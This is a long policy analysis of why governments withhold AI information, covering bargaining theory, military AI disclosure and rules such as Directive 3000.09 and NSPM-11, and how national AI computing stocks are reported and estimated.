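Commercial and security reasons can be hard to separate because both involve someone learning a secret and adapting to it. They differ in who adapts and what harm they do. In 1967, according to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. This was a fairly pure commercial worry, since the officials raised no risk to West German security beyond the civilian nuclear program and saw a benefit in letting Moscow verify that they weren't building a bomb. With AI, a Chinese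 laboratory that copied an American training method could take customers from the company that invented it and also supply the Chinese military. An official who called the method a matter of national security could be sincere and still be protecting the company's sales.

### Bargaining: when doubt is worth something

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both lose something by fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each $20. Each expects $30 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if one state would win with probability p, and war would cost it a and its opponent b, as fractions of the disputed amount, then both do better than fighting if that state gets a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon argues that one reason rational states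 can still fail to reach such a settlement is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can gain by misrepresenting them.

A simple example shows how much doubt can be worth. A state proposes how to divide something worth 1 with a rival, such as the gains from an agreement on AI. If the rival refuses, the two enter a contest, such as a war or a round of trade restrictions. The rival may be weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. The contest reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A weak rival therefore expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a contest and accepts that share, while a strong one expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and needs at least that much.

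| Share offered to the rival | If the rival is weak | If the rival is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Accepts; the proposer keeps 0.7 | Refuses; the proposer expects 0.2 from the contest |
| 0.6 | Accepts; the proposer keeps 0.4 | Accepts; the proposer keeps 0.4 |

Let q be the probability the proposer assigns to the rival being strong. The low offer is worth 0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q to the proposer, which equals 0.7 − 0.5q. The high offer is worth 0.4 for certain. The proposer therefore makes the high offer only if q is above 0.6.

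If the proposer puts the probability that its rival is strong at 0.65, the low offer is worth 0.375 to it, less than the high offer, so it makes the high one. A weak rival then receives 0.6, when it would get 0.3 if the proposer knew the truth. It would lose the extra 0.3 if new information pushed the proposer's belief just below 0.6, so a weak state near that threshold has reason to refuse even requests that look minor. A strong rival gets 0.6 whether or not it reveals its strength, and as long as it stays silent, a weak rival can do the same without being identified as weak.

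At a belief of 0.3, the low offer is worth 0.55, and the proposer makes it. A strong rival refuses, and the resulting contest wastes 0.2. Now the strong rival wants the proposer to know its strength. (In the bare arithmetic it only breaks even, because it expects 0.6 from the contest and a well-informed proposer would offer exactly 0.6. It gains if the proposer would add even 0.01 to be sure of acceptance.)

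A strong state can't just announce its strength, because a weak rival would say the same thing to get 0.6. Fearon shows that the proposer won't change its demand in response to an announcement that involves no risk or sacrifice. To be believed, the strong state has to do something that a weak one couldn't do or wouldn't risk. Fearon's examples include mobilizing troops and signing alliances. With AI, the state might let the other side watch a model complete a task that no weaker model could manage.

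Such a demonstration may reveal too much. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Sharing this might have won concessions and avoided the war. But the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Japan therefore concealed its strength for security reasons, even though it had a bargaining reason to reveal it.

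Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, examined the same choice in long peacetime rivalries. A capability can impress a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that knows about it may find a countermeasure. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the rival may not be able to counter it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated a further risk, that the technology will spread. This risk seems particularly relevant to AI, where a demonstration shows every competitor that a capability is possible and worth pursuing.

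A state can also bargain with its participation in a channel. Weisiger (2024) suggests in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that some Russian officials would rather save nuclear arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. He also argues that the more the United States emphasizes the importance of the hotline between Washington and Beijing, the more China can show resolve by not answering it. The same could happen with the new channel for AI incidents, which the United States proposed. China might hold back alerts because it believes the United States values them enough to offer something in return.

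### Signs an observer can look for

The theories predict different government behavior. No single sign is conclusive, but several that point the same way can make one reason much more likely than another.

| Sign | Security reason | Commercial reason | Bargaining reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | Close allies and cleared officials, but not rivals | The government's own regulator, in confidence, but not competitors, even in allied countries | Anyone who won't pass it to the other side of the negotiation |
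| The method becomes known anyway | Secrecy loses most of its point | Secrecy loses most of its point | Officials may still refuse to confirm the facts |
| Which facts come out, and when | Facts that would help an attacker stay secret, even if they are flattering | Facts that would help a competitor stay secret, even if they would help the government's case | Flattering facts come out, often around the time of talks |
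| What would buy disclosure | Limits on what the other side sees | Confidentiality rules or protection from copying | A concession, possibly on an unrelated subject |

The easiest sign to check is often **who is told**. If a government shares a finding with two allies but not with companies in its own country, it is probably not worried about competitors. If a regulator has the details but allied governments don't, that suggests a commercial reason. The sign is weaker when a government tells nobody. Carnegie and Carson describe how the United States kept quiet in 1978 about clear indications that Pakistan had misled it over a secret nuclear weapons program, although publicity would have helped other countries to act. Intelligence agencies may withhold information even from allies to protect a source.

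A government has much less reason to protect a method once it becomes known. Carnegie and Carson note that disclosure does little harm if others already know how a state collects its intelligence, or if they can't adapt. Suppose a government classifies a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and a university then publishes the same technique. If the government was withholding it for security reasons, it can now discuss it. If it still won't say whether its own models are vulnerable, it may be concerned about how the answer would look. It may also be protecting something the publication didn't reveal, such as how many of its systems have the flaw, so an analyst should check exactly what became public.

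Any state likes to publish **flattering facts**, and Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal whatever it can prove and would benefit from revealing. The useful comparison is therefore between flattering and unflattering facts that would help an attacker equally. If a government publishes its model's score on a test when the model comes first, but withholds the score on the same test when it comes fourth, neither security nor an ordinary trade secret explains the difference. Selective release can also serve a military purpose. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft to show how a government can reveal new weapons for strategic effect. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such revelations can lead a rival to waste money on the wrong defenses.

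Offers to exchange information are common in all kinds of negotiations, so what a government asks for in return is better evidence of its reasons than the offer itself. A government with a security reason might ask the other side to open an equivalent site, since that would restore the balance between them. If it offers its safety test results in return for lower tariffs, it evidently believes that the harm from disclosing them would be acceptable.

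The unpublished American framework for testing models before release doesn't fit neatly into the security, commercial or bargaining category. Competing companies can see it, so it is unlikely to contain secrets that one of them wants to keep from the others. Withholding it from allies would be odd if China were the only worry, although each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. No official appears to have offered the text in exchange for anything. Security is a plausible reason for withholding the parts that describe how officials measure a model's ability to attack computer systems. The rest may be withheld for reasons unrelated to what a rival could gain.

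### Embarrassment, domestic politics and habit

Officials may withhold information because it would make them look bad. By the second half of the INF negotiations, the Soviet political leadership had concluded that its military was resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Inspections would embarrass the generals without much effect on the balance of power, so the leaders overruled the generals. A likely sign that embarrassment is the motive is that officials also hide the information from their own superiors, auditors or legislature. Another is that disclosure follows soon after the responsible people leave.

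Embarrassment can be hard to distinguish from bargaining, since both lead officials to suppress unflattering facts. If an AI testing agency has lost half its staff, its head may want to hide that from ministers to protect his or her own standing, while the ministers may want to hide it from a rival state to protect their negotiating position. An analyst who knows only that the staffing figures are secret can't tell which motive explains the secrecy.

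Domestic politics can also lead a government to withhold information, even when a foreign rival would learn nothing useful from it. In July 1914, German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hid how strongly he was backing Austria's plans against Serbia. Fearon explains that the chancellor expected the truth to make Germany look like the aggressor, which could have lost him the support of the Social Democrats and turned British opinion further against Germany. The secrecy also hurt him, because he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. When a government is worried only about the reaction at home, it may brief foreign officials privately while telling its own public nothing, and it may disclose the information after an election or a vote.

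Sometimes a state withholds information without anyone having weighed the reasons. An office may mark every document of a certain kind as confidential because it always has, and an official who gains nothing by approving a foreign request may leave it unanswered. In such cases the rule tends to cover trivial and important items alike, and officials struggle to name the harm that disclosure would do. The simplest check is to have someone more senior ask again. If one phone call from a minister gets the document released, withholding it probably protected little.

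### How much the signs can prove

Officials tend to cite security whatever their motive, so their citing it is weak evidence that security is the real reason. Suppose officials cite security 95% of the time when it is the real reason and 80% of the time when it is not. An observer who starts at even odds should then be only about 54% confident that the reason is security. Behavior can be more informative. Suppose a government with a security reason has a 10% chance of publishing only its good test scores, and one with a bargaining reason has a 60% chance. An observer who starts at even odds between those two reasons and sees a government do this should be about 86% confident that the reason is bargaining. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI, but behavior is probably much stronger evidence than stated reasons.

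A state can also have several motives at once, as Japan did in 1904. A defense ministry may want to hide a system's weaknesses, the company that built it may want to protect its methods, and a trade negotiator may find the secrecy useful. When there is no single reason, it is more productive to ask which reason would be enough by itself to keep the information secret, because removing the others won't lead to disclosure.

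An analyst who can influence the request can learn more by changing it so that one reason no longer applies than by watching. If a government says that a rival would use its answer to plan an attack, someone can propose a version that leaves out the locations. If a company is worried about competitors, someone can offer to show its answer only to a reader who will keep it confidential. A government that accepts was probably telling the truth, as the superpowers were when they accepted a narrower inspection. One that refuses every version and can't explain what is wrong with them probably has another reason.

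Even a state's refusal of a safeguard can mislead, because the state may doubt that the safeguard will work. The international inspectors in Iraq were supposed to serve the United Nations, not Washington, but Iraq still had grounds to treat them as a threat to the regime because the CIA had used earlier teams for its own purposes. An observer who didn't know that would have seen Iraq reject a reasonable safeguard and drawn the wrong conclusion about its reasons.

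## Military and intelligence AI programs

Three of the channels exclude military AI, yet armed forces publish a fair amount about it on their own. A defense ministry may publish its approval rules in full but nothing about how often its systems fail, so it is more useful to assess openness separately for policy and legal review, budgets and organization, systems in service, performance, targeting and intelligence uses, and nuclear command. For each, an analyst can look for a dated government document, check that it is still in force, and note the questions it leaves unanswered.

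### Rules and legal reviews

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The Pentagon's main rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first published in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. Under it, commanders must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the weapons approved, rejected or granted a waiver under the directive.

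On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, known as NSPM-11. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, a change that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from governance first to speed first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report from China's state news agency on a Washington Post investigation. The Pentagon published the earlier versions, so keeping a finished update secret would break with its usual practice and be good evidence of withholding. But the Pentagon may have missed the deadline, so the update is more fairly described as overdue until there is evidence that it exists.

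China has published principles but few procedures. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention, can't be switched off, kills indiscriminately, and develops its behavior beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China's opposition to it reveals little about what the Chinese military is building. China has no public counterpart to the American directive, and outsiders can't tell which officials would have to approve an autonomous weapon. Britain published a directive in 2024 that assigns responsibility for AI risks within its defense ministry.

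A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Britain and China are parties, and the United States, though not a party, reviews its weapons under its own policy. The protocol doesn't require states to publish the results, and very few do.

### Budgets and organization

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first to include a separate total for autonomous systems, $13.4 billion. That total covers drones, ships and the software that runs them, not just AI. American intelligence agencies publish totals for all their spending but not the amount spent on AI. China announced a defense budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025 but gave no figure for AI. Britain said in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on digital capabilities, including a "digital targeting web" to connect its sensors and weapons.

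In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) estimated from public procurement records that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They searched more than 66,000 records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies published over eight months of 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Public records omit secret contracts, so the true figure could be much higher. The estimate isn't comparable with the American $13.4 billion, because the two figures cover different things and are about five years apart.

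Governments are fairly open about how their militaries are organized. China announced in April 2024 that it was dissolving its Strategic Support Force and creating separate forces for information support, cyberspace and aerospace. An analyst can infer from this which force probably runs military networks, but not which of the three develops AI models.

### Systems in service and how well they work

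Governments readily publicize their military AI systems. The United States has long acknowledged Maven, which uses AI to find objects in images from drones and satellites, and has published the value of several Maven contracts. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed unmanned aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Ukraine regularly announces new drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with the pilot.

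Performance figures for military AI rarely become public. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported US Army figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and the AI system Maven about 60%, though Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. The Pentagon's testing office publishes an annual report on major weapons, but since the 2021 edition it has left some results out of the public version. China has no comparable public report.

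A state that disclosed only a system's average accuracy would withhold most of what an enemy wants to know. Suppose a system recognizes 63% of tanks in clear weather and 30% in snow, and a tenth of the images show snow. Its average is then about 60%. An enemy who knows only the average learns that the system often misses tanks, while one who has the breakdown learns to move tanks when it snows. The average could still be very useful to a legislator deciding whether the system is worth its price.

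### Targeting, intelligence and nuclear command

The United States has acknowledged that Maven helps staff find targets, and CIA officials said in 2023 that the agency was building a chatbot to help its analysts search public sources. Neither disclosure shows how many strikes began with a machine's suggestion or how often an analyst overruled one. China appears to have published nothing comparable about its intelligence services.

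Most of what is public about AI in Israeli targeting comes from people who used it. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the military had checked a sample and found Lavender wrong about 10% of the time. If the sample was representative, the system wrongly marked around 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It didn't publish its own error rate, so outsiders can't check either account.

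Governments' public promises about human control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only the decision, while the American promise also covers the actions that inform it. If an AI system misread radar data as incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, that would satisfy the statement with Xi, because a human made the decision. None of these governments has published an account of where its warning systems already use AI.

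### What states have promised one another

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing governments agree to release "appropriate" information on how they carry out its measures, but each decides what is appropriate, so a government could comply by publishing a page of principles. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 omitted that sentence.

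The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the call to action at the first summit in 2023 but not the Blueprint for Action at the second in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, but the United States and China did not.

Governments may share more at the regional meetings that prepare for these summits. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports on five held in 2025 with the help of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Organizers invited states to share their national strategies and good practices, and to discuss how they were integrating AI into their armed forces, "if at all". Participants also worked through a fictional scenario about buying and using AI for electronic warfare, drone swarms and decision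 support. They told organizers which assurances they would want from a supplier, without having to describe a real system. The exercise was a clever way to get officials talking about a sensitive subject, but it produced information only on what they value, not on what their armies own. Afina also found large differences in expertise and readiness, so some countries may have shared little because they had few activities to report.

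In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked member states for their views on military AI, focusing on uses other than autonomous weapons. The secretary-general published his first report on the subject in 2025, and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. Bruun and colleagues found that many international discussions in 2025 were still about agreeing on terms and identifying concerns.

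States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they gave a group of experts three years to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks the countries that came to support the draft as a basis for negotiations. The draft's five parts cover what counts as such a weapon, how the laws of war apply, what to prohibit or regulate, other ways to comply, and who is accountable, but none is about declaring or inspecting weapons.

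The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon would affect disclosure if states ever began reporting these weapons. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets themselves. Most other states thought selecting and engaging targets was enough. Suppose analysts identify twelve vehicles and load their positions into a drone, which picks one and attacks it. The narrower definition might exclude this drone, in which case its owner would have nothing to report.

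On the last day of the experts' talks, in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats cut several clauses from the draft. The cut clauses Tan lists required weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to consider ethics, and a human to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the same Washington Post investigation. The diplomats worked in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. The two countries had brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the final report for not reflecting all the progress, but calls it a good enough basis for negotiations.

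The two countries more likely made these cuts to keep other governments from holding them to the rules than to protect a secret. The Pentagon's 2023 directive is public and contains several similar requirements. A state that promises reliable weapons can expect other governments to ask for evidence that they are reliable.

In November the convention's members met to decide what to do next. A majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The UN's disarmament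 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass was half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Any one country can still block the result, and the agreed wording doesn't mention reporting.

### Trump and Xi on human involvement

The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on November 19 is even less specific. Bessent described it three ways in a single interview, according to AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

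A navy trying to comply with the understanding would face different requirements under each of the three versions. Suppose it sends out 200 drones under one admiral's order, and the drones choose their own targets for the next six hours. The first version would require a human for each choice of target. Under the second, compliance depends on whether a single drone strike is a major action. The operation complies with the last version because a human was involved at the start. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

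Even a precisely worded agreement would be difficult to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. An inspector would have to see the code or the records of real missions, and military rivals refuse that sort of access.

None of the arrangements, from the 2023 declaration to the Trump-Xi understanding, requires a government to list its systems or prove anything about them, so a state that keeps them secret is not breaking a promise to disclose them. It is still withholding information, because its armed forces have that information and its officials choose every year what to publish.

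### What domestic inventories leave out

Some governments require their agencies to publish lists of the AI they use. In the United States, April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office tells agencies to do so every year. The 2024 lists covered more than 1,700 uses, including a model that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to find veterans at high risk of suicide. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are among the government's largest users of AI, don't have to publish such a list. The guidance also doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system.

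The Biden administration had also told national security agencies to keep inventories of their high-impact AI uses for officials to read, in a framework under the memorandum that NSPM-11 has replaced. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 calls for new policies on managing, buying and using AI. The future of the inventories probably depends on those policies. If an agency stops keeping its inventory, even a government that wanted to share the information might no longer have it in one place.

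Supporters and critics of the memorandum disagree about how much control remains. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to ensure that AI systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. A public count of systems and reviews would help settle the disagreement, but the law doesn't require one.

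### What gets out anyway

Military purchases leave records. A procurement notice may give the buyer, the quantity, the delivery date and the problem the buyer wants to solve. If an air base asks for software to recognize ships in radar images, it probably doesn't already have software that does this well enough. The notice doesn't show whether the product arrived or worked, and a military that knows foreigners read its notices can stop posting them.

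Contracts with AI companies can reveal what uses a military wants permission for. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and described their purpose only in general terms. More became public in February 2026, when Anthropic publicly refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute showed that the Pentagon wanted a contract without those limits, but not whether it planned either use.

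Such disputes may become rarer. According to Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Companies that want the business now have a reason to accept the government's terms without a public argument. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have orders to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies. More company employees will then know something about intelligence work, which increases the number of people who could disclose it.

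Weapons recovered in war can reveal what hardware a state uses. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published its analysis of the V2U, a Russian drone that it said could find and choose targets using AI. It had recovered examples and identified the drone's computer as one built around an Nvidia module, so Russia had little left to protect about the choice of chip. The analysis couldn't show how often the drone picked the wrong target, because that takes records of many flights. For the same reason, battlefield evidence is a poor guide to how common a weapon is. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike by themselves had been used in a few places but were not yet widespread, and no government has published figures to confirm or correct this.

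### Which reason fits which secret

Security is the most convincing reason for withholding detailed performance figures, such as Maven's results in snow. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, which also suggests that security is the reason, because the United States was willing to let allies use a system whose weaknesses it hides from rivals. The data used by a targeting system are sensitive too, because if an army reveals that it found a commander by combining phone records with drone video, other commanders will stop carrying their phones.

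Parades and selective announcements look more like bargaining than defensive secrecy. When China drives an underwater drone through Beijing, it deliberately shows foreign officers the drone's size and shape, but not whether it can find a ship. A purely defensive policy would keep the whole vehicle covered. The parade may also be for Chinese viewers, so it doesn't prove that Beijing wants to influence a negotiation. Either way, it should hardly change estimates of how well the drone works, because a country with a bad drone could hold the same parade.

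Commercial reasons for secrecy apply mostly to supplier contracts. A company that sells the same targeting software to several armies doesn't want one customer to know what another paid, or competitors to see the code. An allied ministry that signs a confidentiality agreement should still be able to get the test results. If it is refused, the supplier's interests probably aren't the reason.

These reasons don't explain all of the missing information. It is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from learning how many legal reviews the Pentagon completed last year, or a competitor from learning how many waivers it granted.

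### Does secrecy also hide failures?

Critics object that an army can cite security to hide weapons that are unsafe or break the laws of war. Those laws require a force to distinguish civilians from military targets, so a lawyer wants to know how often a system mistakes one for the other. Suppose a system scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the 980 civilian vehicles, or about 20. Its makers could accurately advertise that it finds 90% of military vehicles and clears 98% of civilian ones, even though more than half the vehicles it flags are civilian.

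If an army's AI system misses two military vehicles and wrongly flags 20 civilian ones, an enemy would mostly want to know about the misses, and a lawyer about the false alarms. In principle, the army could publish the number of false alarms and keep the number of misses secret.

Officers reply that the two error rates are connected, because a system set to flag fewer civilians will usually miss more tanks. They also argue that an enemy that knows which civilian vehicles confuse the system can disguise its own vehicles to look like them, or park decoys near a school to provoke an unlawful strike. The system's error rate also differs from the army's, they say, because people review the alerts. Finally, they say that military lawyers, independent testers and legislators with security clearances can check the figures even if the public can't.

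The reply about decoys is a strong reason to withhold detailed results but a fairly weak reason to withhold a single rate. The reply about human review is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of that review, which armies don't publish either. The last reply, that outsiders can leave the matter to insiders, depends on how well those insiders check. This reply became harder to defend in May 2025, when the US defense secretary cut the Pentagon's independent testing office to about half its size.

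An accident in 2003 suggests that armies can publish more about failures than they usually do. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot is an automated system that predates modern AI, but it failed in a similar way when its computer classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. Britain published a summary of its inquiry the next year. The causes it listed included the Patriot's broad criteria for recognizing such missiles and a probable fault in the equipment that identified the jet as friendly. The summary told the public what had gone wrong without including the exact settings that an enemy would have needed.

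However, the victims were allied airmen, and their own government wanted answers. Civilians killed in another country's strike rarely have a government pressing for answers on their behalf, so states face the least pressure to publish in the cases where a legal failure is most likely to go unnoticed.

Secrecy about a flaw in a military AI system is more suspicious if it extends to legislators and auditors with security clearances, or if it continues after the army has fixed the flaw or retired the system. A refusal to release simple counts, such as waivers granted or strikes investigated, is less suspicious than it looks. If an army has only one secret autonomous weapon, disclosing one waiver could reveal that the weapon exists.

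## National stocks of AI computing power

China publishes a national figure for AI computing power, although no international transparency arrangement calls for one. The United States does not, so anyone who wants a US figure has to rely on private researchers.

### What a full declaration would contain

A full declaration would list a country's AI chips by type, location, owner and use, and give the share reserved for the government. In an invented example, one entry might record 40,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips in Hohhot, owned by Huawei, with 70% rented to other companies and none reserved for the state. Chip type matters because AI chips differ so much in speed. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export rules, does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as its H100. A government that declared a million chips without naming the type could have as much computing power as a million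 H100s or as little as 150,000 H100s.

Governments would also have to agree on whose stock a chip belongs to. Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia, so a chip in Malaysia could count toward Malaysia's stock based on location or China's based on use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it.

### What China and the United States publish

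At the end of September 2026, China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power", 146% more than a year earlier. 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026), a report from the state news agency, attributes the figure to Xie Cun, a bureau director at China's industry ministry. One EFLOPS is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. In its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), CAICT, the ministry's own think tank, explained that the category covers graphics processors and similar chips that train and run AI.

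These totals are difficult to compare over time because a chip does more operations per second with less precise numbers. CAICT converted its worldwide AI figures to FP32, which uses 32-bit numbers. China's target of 300 EFLOPS for national computing capacity in 2025 was also in FP32, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). But CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported an AI total of 1,880 EFLOPS for March 2026 in FP16, which uses 16-bit numbers.

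Chinese officials most likely switched the units they use to report AI computing power. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gave a total of 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gave 2,185 for June 2026, up 177% in a year, which puts June 2025 at about 789. China can't have multiplied its AI computing power by almost nine in the six months to June 2025.

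If the September total of 2,592 EFLOPS is also in FP16, it equals the capacity of about 2.6 million H100s, since one H100 does about 0.99 × 10^15 such operations per second. The total doesn't show the number of chips, because it could also come from more than 17 million H20s or from a mixture that includes older and weaker chips. Between March and September, the total rose by 712 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 720,000 H100s. The new capacity could have come from Chinese factories, licensed imports, smuggling, or machines that officials hadn't counted before, and the total doesn't show how much came from each.

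The total may not be based on a count of chips in use. CAICT calculated its world figure by multiplying the number of AI chips shipped in each of the last six years by the average performance of that year's chips, then adding the results. This method counts chips that failed after two years or were never installed as working capacity.

The Chinese government probably now has a list of sites covering most of the country's AI computing power. The ministry announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. CGTN reported in April that a national platform for monitoring and dispatch had connected 1,370 EFLOPS, which would be 73% of the March total if both figures use the same unit. Sending work to a computer requires knowing where it is and what it can run. The government publishes the total and the fact that more than 80% of it is in eight regional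 hubs. Officials choose what to release from this system, so the rest counts as withheld.

US agencies publish detailed data related to AI computing power, but no national total. The Census Bureau publishes monthly spending on data center construction. A Department of Energy laboratory estimated that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of about 20 gigawatts. *AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts investment in data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double the earlier share. None of these figures isolates AI chips, because the spending also covers buildings and cables, and the electricity also powers email and video streaming. Customs data have the same limitation. *Trade in AI-Related Products* finds that such products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, but that share measures dollar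 value and covers all products used to build and run AI infrastructure.

Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data to compare AI capacity across countries and cautioned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. Their reliance on Epoch suggests they had no official count they could publish, though an intelligence agency may have one.

The OECD has worked for several years on a common measure of national AI computing power. In 2023 it published a blueprint for national AI computing plans, in which it noted how little comparable data existed. It has since counted the places where large cloud companies rent out AI chips, which shows whether a country has AI chips for rent but not how many.

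| Item in a full declaration | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | National figure, several times a year | No national figure |
| Chip types | No national breakdown | No national breakdown |
| Location | Share in eight hubs | No national list, but local permits identify many sites |
| Owner | Some company announcements | Spending in company filings |
| Use | No national breakdown | No national breakdown |
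| Share reserved for government | Not published | Not published |

### How outsiders count chips

The most complete estimates are based on chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply most of the world's AI computing power. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of 15 million in January 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. Such figures go out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Sales data also overstate the computing power in use, since buyers need time to install the chips.

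Company filings help show who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are listed American companies that report their spending to investors, so the owners of much of the United States' AI computing power can't easily hide how much they buy.

**Customs records** help to show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these with data on domestic production to give the most recent country shares. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The UN panel cited older shares of 75% and 15%, but those came from a list of known large machines, so the lower Chinese figure doesn't prove that China's share has fallen.

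Customs records are a poor measure of AI chip imports because the chips usually cross borders inside servers, which officials classify as computers. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips to account for what it uses. Official data show imports of only $40 billion, about 3% of the world total, so counting only imports classified as chips would miss most of the chips that arrive.

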